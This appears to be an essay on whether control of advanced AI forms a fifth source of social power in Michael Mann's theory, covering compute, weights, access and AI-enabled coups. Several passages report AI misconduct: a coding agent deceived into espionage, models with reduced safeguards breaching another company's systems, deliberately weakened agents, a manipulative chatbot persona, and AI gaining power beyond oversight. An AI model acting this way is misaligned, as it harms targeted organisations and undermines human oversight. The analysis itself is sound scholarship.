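# Whether control of advanced AI is a fifth source of social power

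## Mann's four sources of social power and what it means to control advanced AI

The sociologist Michael Mann explains the history of human societies through four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. A few companies and governments now control AI systems that do work that used to need teams of trained people. The question is whether that control is a fifth source of social power, or whether AI is a technique that holders of Mann's four sources use.

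Social power is the capacity to attain goals through, with or over other people. Authors differ on how much conflict the definition should include. Mann defines power in the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (2012) as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Domhoff, in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* (2012), preferred "the ability to achieve desired social outcomes", because that wording does not imply that all power is ultimately coercive.

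Both distinguish collective power, which is what people can do together, from distributive power, which is what some people can do to others. Most relationships involve both. Workers and employers fight over wages, but they also have to cooperate for either to earn a living. Between 1900 and 2010, farming and industry became productive enough to support a rise in the world's population from 1.6 billion to almost 7 billion. That was a huge gain in collective power, but it doesn't show who had power over whom. The two kinds of power are easy to confuse in the case of AI. A model that speeds up medical research adds to collective power. A company that decides which hospitals may use the model exercises distributive power, and the argument over a fifth source is mostly about decisions like that.

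### The four sources

Mann (1986) set out the four sources in the first of the four volumes of *The sources of social power*. In this theory, a source of social power is a kind of organized network that gives people a distinct means of attaining goals and has causal effects of its own. The goals can be anything, so a bishop may use a church to get rich, and a general may use an army to spread a faith.

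In *The sources of social power revisited*, Mann (2006) stressed that his sources are real networks of people, unlike the forms of power in Pierre Bourdieu's sociology, which are resources that individuals hold. In the *Introduction* to a 2006 collection of essays on Mann, Schroeder applies this to ideas: an ideology has no effect unless a network or organization carries it. By the same reasoning, a fifth source would have to be a way of organizing people around AI, not just ownership of something valuable.

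Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. After the western Roman Empire broke up, many small, weak states divided its territory, and the Catholic Church gave them all common rules of conduct. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff follows Mann in arguing that these rules helped private property and trade develop where no state was strong enough to protect them.

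Economic power comes from extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming what nature provides. When European trade picked up between about 1150 and 1250, merchants and artisans had their own institutions, with an independence that Mann finds in no other civilization. Domhoff writes that trading networks also mattered in China but remained under state control.

Mann defines military power as the social organization of concentrated lethal violence. In his 1986 book he used the looser phrase "concentrated coercion". He later dropped it because an employer who threatens to fire a worker also coerces, without an army. Between 1302 and 1315, foot soldiers fighting with spears in close formation beat mounted nobles in a series of battles. Until then, the nobles had dominated the peasantry with their own forces. Afterward, they increasingly needed the state to raise a standing infantry to protect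 their lands.

Political power is the centralized regulation of a territory, and only states have it. A state can hold this power while doing fairly little. A European king in 1505 maintained a household, paid a few counselors, acted as the highest judge, regulated trade across the borders, issued coins and sometimes went to war with the help of loyal barons. Mann estimates that all this cost less than one percent of national wealth. But Domhoff argues that no other network can sustain regulation and courts for long, and that merchants in particular could not do without them.

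In Adereth's *An interview with Michael Mann*, Mann describes military power as his addition to older lists of three sources of power. Many theorists treat armies as part of the state, but Mann keeps military power separate largely because so many armed forces have answered to no state.

### How the networks overlap

The boundaries of the four networks rarely coincide. The medieval Church's teaching spread across many kingdoms, while each king's courts had authority only within his own. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, used General Motors as a modern example. The company ruled the assembly of automobiles and part of the economic prospects of its employees, stockholders and customers, wherever they lived, but it did not rule the territory around Detroit. Mann therefore distrusts talk of "American society" or "French society" as a single whole made up of the four sources.

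None of the four sources is always primary. Marxists treat the economy as primary, and other schools have chosen shared values or the state. Mann finds that the decisive source varies and that combinations matter most often, partly because the sources work in different ways. Armies and states run largely on command and conscious obedience, which Mann calls authoritative power. Markets and beliefs spread without anyone giving orders, and people may hardly notice the constraint. Mann calls this diffused power. Power is most effective when it combines the two, so Mann argues that no single source can determine the overall shape of a society by itself.

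People can also use one kind of power to gain another. Domhoff compares this conversion to the way one form of energy turns into another in physics. In the later Middle Ages, merchants wanted protection on the roads and wars that would open new markets, so they lent kings money for larger armies, converting economic power into military power through the state. The merchants' funding did not make military power a form of economic power. Similarly, a rich company can use its wealth to obtain a powerful AI model, but that does not by itself make control of the model a form of economic power.

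Mann also distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions a state elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. A Chinese emperor had a great deal of it, because in principle he owned all of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it. Infrastructural power is a state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example is taxing income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

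Despotic and infrastructural power vary separately. An emperor could have anyone within his reach executed at will, but most of his subjects were beyond it. The government of a modern democracy reaches nearly everyone, but its leaders cannot kill or expropriate their opponents without overturning the legal order. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to having high levels of both, although Mann thinks they lost some infrastructural power as a result, because neither mobilized its people for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

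### What control of advanced AI consists of

Control of advanced AI is the ability to decide what the most capable AI systems are trained to do, who may use them and for what. Some accounts are broader. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) locates power over AI in control of the conditions under which people finance, build, deploy, access and govern it, which brings in capital markets, technical standards and regulators. That account helps identify who influences AI, but using it as a definition would settle in advance whether control of advanced AI is a fifth source of social power, since finance is already economic power and regulation is already political power. The narrower definition leaves that question open. It has four components.

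The first is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. A developer can keep the weights private or publish them, but it cannot recall published copies. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, presented its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the full weights for release by 27 July.

Compute means the chips and data centers on which developers train and run models. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes up an earlier argument that compute is unusually easy to govern, because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny it to others, and because a few firms control chip design, chip manufacturing and the equipment it requires. The paper treats open weights as necessary but not sufficient for common ownership of AI, since the compute and data that produced a model can remain under others'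 control. The United States and China control about ninety percent of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

Another component of control is choosing a model's goals and limits. In training, a developer shapes what a model will do and refuse, and can add safeguards afterwards. The developer's control over these is far from complete. In September 2025 the American company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Although Anthropic held the weights and had set the limits, the operators directed its coding agent for a time. They told the agent that it was doing defensive security testing, and it then carried out an estimated eighty to ninety percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organizations.

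The last component is the right to grant or refuse access. A developer has this right by default because it can close accounts, and a government can claim it too.

Events in June 2026 showed how widely these components can be separated. Anthropic had just released two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Their report reached the government, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as a licensing requirement that covered any foreign person anywhere, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users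 in allied countries lost access without warning. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate.

The government partly lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Fable 5 became widely available, while Mythos 5 went only to organizations in the United States that the federal government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI also temporarily limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, which the administration had requested but not ordered.

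So Anthropic held the weights and had chosen the models' goals and limits, Amazon supplied much of the compute, and the Commerce Department had a veto over access. Chip suppliers took no part in the dispute, but every company in it depends on the few firms that design and make advanced chips. The veto gave the department real but limited power. It could stop the models from reaching foreigners, but the order did not let it train them for different ends or run them for its own purposes. A laboratory without a cloud company is also in a weak position, since weights are of little use to anyone who cannot run them. Anyone who speaks of "whoever controls AI" is therefore assuming that one organization can hold all the components, or that one component outweighs the rest.

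### Why the question has come up, and the two main answers

Computer security gives a fair idea of what AI systems could do by the second half of 2026. In July, British and American government testers had leading models try to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company took to be an isolated test environment, had found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. An organization that wants such work done can now get some of it done without having to recruit, pay and keep the loyalty of a team of specialists.

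Critics were questioning the length of Mann's list well before this. In *Global Powers*, a 2016 collection on Mann's later volumes, Schroeder objected that Mann does not treat science and technology as a separate source. Mann had already rejected a version of that proposal in 2012. He argued that science adds greatly to collective power but has very little distributive power, because scientists put their results at the service of people who hold the other sources. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies a list of five powers, drawn partly from Mann, to AI. It reaches five by dividing power over information into power over knowledge and power over narratives, and the list does not include AI itself.

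There are two main answers to whether control of advanced AI is a fifth source of social power. One is that it is, because it gives its holders an organization and a means of attaining goals that none of Mann's four sources supplies. The other is that AI is a technique, like literacy, that churches, companies, armies and states can all take up, so there are still only four sources, however much AI strengthens the people who hold them.

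## How armies and states came to count as separate sources of power

Mann's theory has no formal rule for admitting a new source of social power. The closest thing to one is his case for armies and states, the two sources that other theorists dispute. Many count armies as part of the state, and many treat the state as an instrument of a ruling class or of whoever commands the soldiers. Anyone who proposes control of advanced AI as a fifth source faces similar objections that AI is a branch of business or an instrument of government.

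### Why an army is more than a part of the state

Max Weber's definition gives the state a monopoly of force within its territory. Mann adopted most of that definition in 1984 but left out the monopoly, because including it tends to equate the state with military force. Domhoff points out that most historical states did not control all the armed forces in the territory they claimed to regulate. In the twelfth century, even the strongest European king could call out at most 10,000 to 20,000 men, who came under their own lords and sometimes owed him only thirty days' service. Elsewhere, armies existed without a state. ACOUP's *Collections* (2024), a history blog, has a series on how the peoples of pre-Roman Europe raised them.

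The feudal levy is poor evidence that military power is separate from political power. *Interrogations #2 with EOW comments* (Benson and fellow students, 2002) collects students' questions about Mann's theory, with replies by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who led their seminar. One student, Matt Dimick, objected that king and lords each held political and coercive power within their own sphere, so it made no sense to say where the state ended and the army began. Wright answered that political and military power are always linked, but that a necessary link does not make them identical, and that the link varies from one state to another. His logic seems right, but guerrillas and the armies of stateless peoples are better evidence for the separation than the feudal levy.

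Armies have also conquered without orders from a government. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an online essay on conquests by small expeditions. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He acted in the name of the Spanish crown, but the governor of Cuba had commissioned the expedition and then tried to stop it.

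In modern states the army normally answers to the government but remains distinct from it. Domhoff notes that soldiers have their own hierarchy, morale and sense of separateness, which make it possible for ambitious officers to overthrow civilian leaders who look weak. A state can also have political power without much military power of its own. Heiskala (2015), in *Michael Mannin maailmanhistoria ja vallan muodot*, gives Western Europe and Japan after the Second World War as examples. He recalls that in 1991 Belgium's foreign minister, Mark Eyskens, called Europe, which was under American protection, an economic giant, a political dwarf and a military worm.

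Mann's own argument in 1984 is largely about distance. An army can control people's everyday behavior only where troops are close by and the land produces enough surplus to feed them. In practice, this limited such control to pockets of territory and the roads between them. A province much farther away would still hand over tribute, perform rituals of submission and refrain from rebelling rather than risk a punitive expedition.

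Logistics help explain why ancient rulers could conquer more land than they could directly control. In the Near East before Alexander the Great, an army could march about 60 to 75 miles without support, and the limit stayed at or below about 100 miles until the eighteenth century. To go farther, an army had to campaign in several phases or arrange supplies with local allies. Ancient emperors therefore ruled most of their land through local notables, whatever their proclamations claimed. The same gap between conquest and control exists with modern weapons. The Cold War superpowers could install friendly regimes abroad, but they couldn't get those regimes to follow their wishes closely.

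Distance is a better reason to separate military from political power than a distinction Mann drew later. *The rule of war*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, quotes an interview in which he describes political power as resting on routine, rule-governed and mostly non-lethal coercion, and military power as lethal violence with few or no rules. The post objects that modern war is thoroughly bureaucratic and full of law. This is a good objection, because if the absence of rules were what made military power separate, most modern armies would count as political power. Distance still separates the two, since an army bound by many rules can kill people far outside any territory its government rules.

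### Why the state counts although it has no means of its own

An army at least has a means of its own, which is killing. Political power needed a different argument.

Most theories of the state explained it in terms of something else. Marxists, liberals and functionalists saw it as the place where classes and interest groups fight out their differences or where a society's shared values take effect. An older, mainly German tradition saw it as the embodiment of physical force. Mann agreed with the first group that the state is essentially a place, but argued that this is what makes it autonomous.

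He began with a large concession. The state uses military, economic and ideological means like everybody else, "adding no fourth means peculiar to itself". Coinage, good roads and literacy all help a state to rule, but companies and churches can take them up too. So the state can't owe its autonomy to any instrument. (Mann may have softened on this. Mann, in *Wars Rulers Rationality*, names political diplomacy alongside cooperative norms, economic exchange and military power as a way for people to get what they want.)

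The state has autonomy partly because complex societies need binding rules. Custom fails when new problems come up, bargaining over everything is inefficient, and force becomes less effective if rulers rely on it alone. The people who keep the rules also do several jobs, each for different groups. Internal order mainly protects property owners. Merchants want reliable coinage and regulated trade, while people who do no paid work depend on redistribution. Others support war, such as younger sons with no inheritance. Rulers can play such groups off against each other, as Louis Bonaparte did in France with financiers, industrialists, small owners, peasants and workers.

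Mann saw that the state didn't count as a separate source of power just because it was necessary and played people off against each other, since any ruthless committee chair fits that description. He asked whether the state was only a chair on a larger scale.

Mann treats the state as a separate source of power because only the state is inherently centralized over a bounded territory, with authority that radiates from a center and stops at a border. Companies and religions spread across frontiers. By this standard, an organization that rules a territory is political, whoever owns it. The lords of great feudal manors, for example, administered justice and raised soldiers on their land, having taken over those functions from weak kings, and Mann says that such manors became "mini-states".

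Groups that set up a state to serve them can't easily do its work themselves. Mann's examples include General Motors, the Catholic Church and the United States military. Each could keep watch on a government it had propped up, but none could do that government's job without changing its own organization. State officials have permanent posts and decide in one place, while the groups they serve are scattered, and this advantage can let officials pursue their own aims. Mann grants that this autonomy is only partial and often rather small.

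A source of social power can borrow every means it uses from other sources, provided that it organizes people in a way that no other source does. This fits the definition of a source as a network that gives people a distinct means, if the means is the organization itself. Mann does refer to *organizational* means in a passage from the second volume that Heiskala quotes.

Control of advanced AI could be a fifth source of power even if laboratories pay for compute with investors' money and rely on courts to protect their weights, because states also depend on taxes and soldiers and still count as a separate source. A remarkable new capability is not enough, because Mann does not count new instruments as sources of power. Supporters of a fifth source therefore have to show that control of AI organizes people in a new way.

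### Five tests for a fifth source

The two cases yield five tests for a separate source of power: it has its own organization, it has a distinct reach, it is independent of the other sources, it can be converted into them, and it affects events in ways the other sources do not explain. This list is a reconstruction. The first two tests come directly from Mann's arguments about armies and states. Mann also claims that his sources have some independence and some independent effect, but he never says how much is enough. The conversion test comes from Domhoff.

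A power has a separate organization if the people who exercise it form a network of their own, as guerrilla armies do. Statistics has been very useful to people in power, but it doesn't meet this test. It began as a tool of states, large corporations later adopted it, and statisticians work for whoever employs them.

A power has a distinct reach when it covers different people or places from the other sources. Armies meet this test because they can strike well beyond the area a government can administer. The feudal manor with its own court and soldiers does not, because it ruled territory as a state does, only on a smaller scale.

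Power is independent when the holders of other sources of power cannot simply take it back. The commanders of some ancient states gained this independence through conquest. Mann, developing an idea of the Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer, argues with early Rome in mind that conquest gave the central command new resources, and that the command then gained some autonomy from the groups that had set it in motion. War leaders in societies without states usually failed to gain such independence. The anthropologist Pierre Clastres found that these societies took great precautions to keep their war leaders from becoming permanent oppressors. Domhoff lists the methods that small societies used against people who overreached, from gossip and shunning to assassination.

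It would be unreasonable to require each source of power to be fully independent of the others. Benson doubted that parties and moral movements had ever been independent of the dominant class. Wright replied that they did not have to be, since class is not independent of them either. They only need to have consequences that cannot be reduced to class.

One of Domhoff's examples of conversion is the Iranian revolution of 1979, in which religious power generated military power. The Falklands War of 1982 was a failed attempt at conversion. Britain's expedition could defeat and discredit the Argentine regime, but Mann thought it quite incapable of giving the islands a political future. Passing the conversion test proves little by itself, because a useful skill can also bring its owner money or political office.

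The hardest test of a separate source of power is whether it affects events in ways the other sources do not explain. States pass this test in Mann's account of capitalism. In the twelfth century, even the strongest European states absorbed less than two percent of national product and regulated only a small share of disputes. Yet capitalism later developed largely inside these states' borders and overseas spheres of influence, producing a world of national economies. According to Wright, Mann thought capitalism alone would have produced something transnational.

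Military power may fail this test in feudal Europe. The historian Robert Brenner argued that feudal property relations pushed lords to make war and seize territory. If he is right, economic power explains the wars. Mann believes that armies and monarchs had their own reasons for fighting, and Wright considered this a disagreement about substance, not just terms. The case shows that the test is demanding, because one has to find something that the best explanation from the existing sources leaves out.

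None of the accepted sources of social power passes every test in every century. Domhoff writes that for the first 2,500 years of Western civilization, economic networks were extremely local compared with armies and states. So neither one failed test nor one impressive episode should decide whether control of AI counts as a source.

### Other powers that critics have proposed

In *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions*, Heiskala (2016) expands Mann's four sources to six. He replaces ideological power with cultural power and adds natural and artefactual sources (the latter covers things people make). His earlier article on Mann gives examples of what these additions might cover. The Inca Empire surrendered to 100 Spanish foot soldiers and 60 horsemen who arrived on three ships. The Spaniards' weapons and organization explain much of this, but so do European diseases,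 which Mann doesn't mention. A new plow drawn by oxen or horses opened the deep soils of central and northern Europe, which helped move the center of European power away from the Mediterranean.

Diseases and plows affected events, but neither is a source of power by Mann's standard, because an epidemic has no members and plow owners share no organization. A disease is instead a condition under which people use power, and a plow is a technique. If artefacts counted as sources of power, AI would qualify as soon as someone built it, which would settle the question about AI too easily.

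Kinship is a stronger candidate. Clans and families organize people by descent and marriage, and their ties can cross state borders. They matter in modern politics too. In India, kin groups vote as blocs, and political families pass down leadership. Kinship seems to pass at least the tests of separate organization and distinct reach. Since Mann's history begins with the earliest human societies, it is hard to justify leaving kinship off his list by the tests alone.

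Another student in Benson's seminar thought that Mann's list missed the new networks of modern times, beginning with civil society. Replying to the same memo, Wright said that Mann did not mean his four sources to cover all of human reality. They explain large-scale social change, which requires organized power.

Police forces are hard to classify for a different reason. They have weapons and their own hierarchy, and a separate hierarchy is part of the argument for treating military power as a separate source. Mann's later definitions place them under political power because their coercion is routine, follows rules and is mostly non-lethal. Under his older, looser wording, a brutal police force looks much more military. Heiskala notes that the first volume even counted forced labor, such as that used to build the pyramids, as organized physical force.

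Domhoff gives a simpler reason why the list is short. People form organizations for a vast number of purposes, but he thinks only four kinds play a large part in generating power across a whole society. That is a judgment about size, which none of the five tests measures. A candidate could pass them all and still be too minor to list, and a historian who set a slightly lower threshold could add kinship. According to Heiskala, Mann himself treats the four sources as an analytical tool for dealing with a messy reality. On that view, a fifth source belongs on the list if adding it lets people explain some events better than they could with four.

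## The case for a fifth source: AI replaces the people through whom power is exercised

The best case for a fifth source starts from what the other four have in common. A church needs believers, a company needs workers, an army needs soldiers and a state needs officials, and any of these people can stop cooperating. The argument has four steps:

1. Each of the four sources works by winning people's cooperation.
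2. Leaders have to earn, buy or compel that cooperation, and people can withdraw it.
3. AI that does the work of believers, workers, soldiers and officials lets leaders act without them.
4. Whoever directs such AI therefore has a means of attaining goals that belongs to none of the four sources and can stand in for each of them.

Hardly anyone seems to defend this conclusion outright. *The Digital Gorilla* counts AI as an actor beside the state, enterprises and people, not as a source of power. Heiskala proposed an "artefactual" source years ago, though not because of AI. The steps in the argument come mostly from writers who worry instead that ordinary people will lose their influence once nobody needs their work.

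### Why power depends on cooperation

*Power and Leadership* (2018), a formal treatment of Mann's theory, ties each source to a reason people let a leader decide for them. People accept political control because they benefit from belonging to a group, and military control because they want to avoid harm. They accept economic control because they get something in return, and ideological control because their values have changed.

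A trained model appears to follow instructions for none of these reasons. It works without wages or the threat of prison. If the four sources differ in why people comply, a workforce that complies because of its training seems to fall outside all of them.

This argument for a fifth source is probably too quick. Training could count as a kind of ideological power, since it shapes what a model values. A more serious problem is that Mann's theory may not rest on motives. Domhoff, in a passage reposted in P2P Foundation's *Four Power Networks Theory of Michael Mann*, stresses that the theory does not derive from psychological assumptions about human purposes. If Domhoff is right, a new reason for compliance is not a new source of power unless it comes with a new kind of organization.

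The dependence on cooperation is easier to show from history. Heiskala's (2015) Estonian survey of Mann's work, *Sotsiaalse võimu allikad Michael Manni ajaloolises poliitilises sotsioloogias*, describes how centuries of war led European states to collect far more taxes and recruit far more soldiers. The middle class then demanded a say in how the state used its power, and workers and women soon did too.

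*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) generalizes from cases like this. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labor and thought to run, which gives people some influence even where they have no vote. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on human labor and thought.

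Oil states are a partial exception. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the social elite loyal, so its citizens have less power over it. But oil money mainly replaces taxes. The government still needs people to staff its police and ministries, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed human agents for their security forces. The argument for a fifth source extends this case to a government that needs neither taxpayers nor police officers.

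### How AI could replace people in each network

In the economy, the clearest mechanism is the strike, which works because the employer loses output until the workers come back. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that the power to strike could also pass from workers to whoever controls AI. Stopping work has been the main weapon of people with little other power. But if firms and ministries in many countries came to depend on a few AI developers, those developers could withhold AI labor from a whole country. They could also give a customer they disliked a deliberately weakened agent, and the customer would find it hard to prove.

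Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government also can't antagonize its own forces too much, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would weaken both checks.

Automation might also help conquerors hold territory. Heiskala notes that garrisons in ancient empires often fell apart or blended into the local population once they stopped moving. Autonomous weapons would need supplies and repairs, but they would not form ties with the local population.

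The same reasoning applies to coups. An officer who wants to seize the capital has to recruit other officers, and each will hesitate unless he expects the rest to join. Any of them can inform the government. With enough automated force, a small group could skip most of this recruiting.

Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always relied on a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them. A leader with loyal AI systems could carry out decisions directly and would have less reason to keep that coalition satisfied. Stead and Hobbs think the head of a company could likewise have less reason to satisfy the board and senior executives who now act as a restraint.

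Governments rely day to day mainly on officials, who apply general rules to particular cases and can delay or soften an order they think is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues observe that successfully controlled AI systems do not build their own power bases or challenge their superiors out of conviction. Rulers who worry about disloyal officials would find that attractive even without any savings.

Ideological power is the hardest case. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as things that compete to spread and have always needed people to carry them. A belief that badly harmed the communities holding it tended to disappear, because those communities lost out to others. AI could keep such a belief in circulation with few human believers.

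Their early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so text about Sydney entered the training data of later models. Even Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

The example doesn't show that an idea can spread without people, since people did much of the spreading. More fundamentally, AI can replace the missionaries but not the converts, because a preacher whose congregation consists of machines has no power over anyone.

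So the third step is too broad. A leader exercises power through some people and over others. AI could replace many of the first group, such as workers, soldiers, officials and propagandists. It does not replace the customers, conquered populations, citizens and converts in the second group, who can still refuse to buy, obey or believe. The argument still holds, because a leader who needs fewer helpers has more freedom of action.

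Carvalho thinks some elites might eventually stop needing customers as well. Suppose a wealthy family owns a car factory. Today it has to sell cars to pay for food, clothes and staff. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots, grow what it needs on its own land and sell nothing. Carvalho contrasts this family with a feudal lord, who was also very rich but still needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith.

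The self-sufficient family is a poor example of social power, because it can attain many of its goals without other people and social power always involves them. The family gains social power when it uses the robots to keep others off its land. It also gains some when it deals with people who need it more than it needs them, because being able to walk away is a great advantage in bargaining. AI may therefore mostly strengthen bargaining positions within existing relationships, which would make the case for a fifth source weaker than the four steps suggest.

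### Who would direct the AI

The fourth step assumes that somebody directs the AI. Kulveit and colleagues cannot be cited for this. They think that AI labor may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and that much of the power people lose could pass to AI systems instead of to a small human elite. If that happened, control of advanced AI would be a power that no person or organization fully had. (Whether AI systems might then hold power for aims of their own is a separate question.)

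A coup using AI has a similar weakness. A plotter who replaces other officers with AI loses the people who could have monitored it.

Carvalho is a better source for the missing premise. Carvalho asks who will control the people who control the AI, and predicts that new elites will emerge "with novel sources of power". That phrase comes close to the thesis, but Carvalho's account of where the power comes from is fairly conventional. AI developers come to dominate the market, governments give them money, security and exemptions from regulation, and the state and the AI industry grow together until the boundary between them disappears. In Mann's terms, this is a close alliance of economic and political power, and merging with the state would deprive the developers of the independence that a separate source requires.

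Carvalho also presents all this as a worst case. It requires human-level AI and, for much physical work, capable robots.

### The people AI still depends on

One objection is that AI does not remove the need for cooperation. Its controllers depend on chip makers, electricity suppliers, cloud companies, their own staff and courts that protect their property. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* goes further and denies that AI is an autonomous driver of social change.

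As with states, dependence alone does not disqualify a source. The number of people a leader depends on and how quickly they can act matter more. A general strike can stop a country within a day. If a chip maker stops deliveries, a developer can keep using the chips it already has, so for a while the chip maker limits the developer's growth more than its current power. An electricity company or a cloud provider could shut the developer down at once. But these suppliers are few, and a government could probably pay or coerce them more easily than it could an entire workforce.

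That reply works, but it changes the argument. AI reduces the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs, though not to zero, and changes who they are. Those who remain may even gain leverage, because TSMC is much harder to replace than a striking factory worker.

Developers and their partners have already tried to become less dependent on others. Carvalho's examples include Amazon's purchase of a nuclear-powered data center in Pennsylvania for $650 million and OpenAI's plans for its own chip. By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes spreading data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. The proposal assumes that dependence on others can restrain whoever controls the most capable AI, but that it might not last without deliberate effort.

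People might also resist before AI can replace them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that the feedback loops in their account only make matters worse, whereas historically people have organized against technologies and changed how others used them. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

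Kulveit and colleagues answer that a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to a competitor that doesn't, so those who resist end up with less influence over what happens. This is plausible for a single firm in a competitive market, but less convincing for a whole profession or a large state, which can change the rules that others compete under. Workers and soldiers are also strongest before the replacement is complete, when their refusal to work still causes disruption. Jedlička's criticism is therefore a reason not to treat the third step as a safe prediction, but it does not show that control of AI would fail to be a separate source of power if the replacement happened.

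### Whether power only moves among the existing four

If AI does replace the people through whom power is exercised, power would become far more concentrated, but Mann's four sources may still be enough to describe the change. Owners of capital would gain at the expense of workers, commanders at the expense of soldiers, and rulers at the expense of officials. Political power might gain most overall, because people with money, weapons or a following tend to use them to obtain it. Carvalho's wording fits this reading, since the people who no longer need labor are the holders of "financial capital and political power".

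Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income as a category distinct from both labor and capital. This might seem to help the case for a fifth source, but they offer it as a way to track how much influence people are losing. A useful statistical category need not correspond to a source of power. (Labor's share of income is a related but separate issue.)

A more promising reply is that money and office might not be enough to get the AI. If anyone with money could buy the same AI labor, the power would belong to whoever had the money. Control of AI adds power beyond that of money and office only if the controller can refuse a rich customer or a government, and the refused party can't get comparable AI elsewhere.

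In Carvalho's account, a few developers can threaten to cut others off if the best systems continue to need huge investment and secret knowledge. If the best systems turn out to be cheap, small organizations can run their own and the threat no longer works. Carvalho thought this second outcome had become much more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He still expected some concentration, perhaps among companies that sell applications built on other people's models, as happened with Google and Amazon on the internet. Governments might also restrict who may run powerful models, which would protect the leading developers from competition.

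A company that dominates the market for AI applications has economic power, and a developer whose advantage comes from a government restriction owes it to political power, so neither example gives much support to a fifth source. The case is strongest when a few organizations have much better models than anyone else can obtain, for reasons that neither money nor law can quickly change.

Military power arguably does not depend on scarcity in this way. Even when weapons are common, a well-organized army will beat a crowd with the same weapons. Likewise, if everyone had capable AI, an organization that could coordinate a million copies would probably have an advantage over someone running one. But running a million copies would take a great deal of compute, which again raises the question of whether the advantage is simply wealth.

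### Whether control of AI forms a network of its own

The most damaging objection is that replacing people in the four existing networks does not create a fifth. Kings who hired mercenaries in place of feudal levies changed their armies a great deal, but they were still using military power. Likewise, an automated army still exercises military power, and an automated ministry is still part of the state. In Heiskala's account of Mann's theory, the networks come first and the means of power grow out of them, so something that only improves the means inside existing organizations does not create a new network.

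The best reply is that the AI replacements may be more alike than the people they replace. A company's clerks, an army's officers and a ministry's lawyers have different loyalties. If all three organizations switch to the same few models, the developers of those models will have set goals and limits for the staff of all three.

Stead and Hobbs mention that someone could assign specific loyalties to AI systems. A developer whose models stayed loyal to it while working for others would have a chain of command running through companies, armies and ministries at once. Its control would be centralized like a state's, but it would extend over models instead of a territory. A religious order with members at several royal courts had a little of this kind of control, although its members were people who could break with the order.

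This would be a new way of organizing power, and it meets the objection, but it requires much more than a developer's ability to withhold its product. Anthropic cut off many customers when it shut down its two newest models in June 2026. A dominant supplier of oil or medicine could do the same, and that would be economic power. To hold a separate source of power, a developer would have to direct the work its models do inside other organizations, against the wishes of the people who run those organizations.

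An organization such as an army may be able to remove a model's loyalty to its developer if it runs its own copy on its own computers and can test and retrain that copy. If it succeeds, the army's chain of command controls the model, and the developer has no more power over the army than a rifle maker has.

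## The case against: AI is a technique that every kind of power can use

People who think AI is only a technique expect that most organizations will retrain and run their own copies of a model, as an army might, and gain a tool but not a new kind of power. Mann made a similar argument about writing in his 1984 essay on the state.

### How writing escaped the states that invented it

Writing started as bookkeeping by scribes in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states, who used picture signs to record who owned what and who owed what to the community. Cuneiform, a simpler script with signs for syllables, later replaced the pictures, but still only the bureaucracy used it. From the Akkadian empire of the third millennium BC onward, it stabilized the rulers' courts and communications. Mann concludes that literacy at this stage supported despotism, apparently in alliance with a class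 of property owners.

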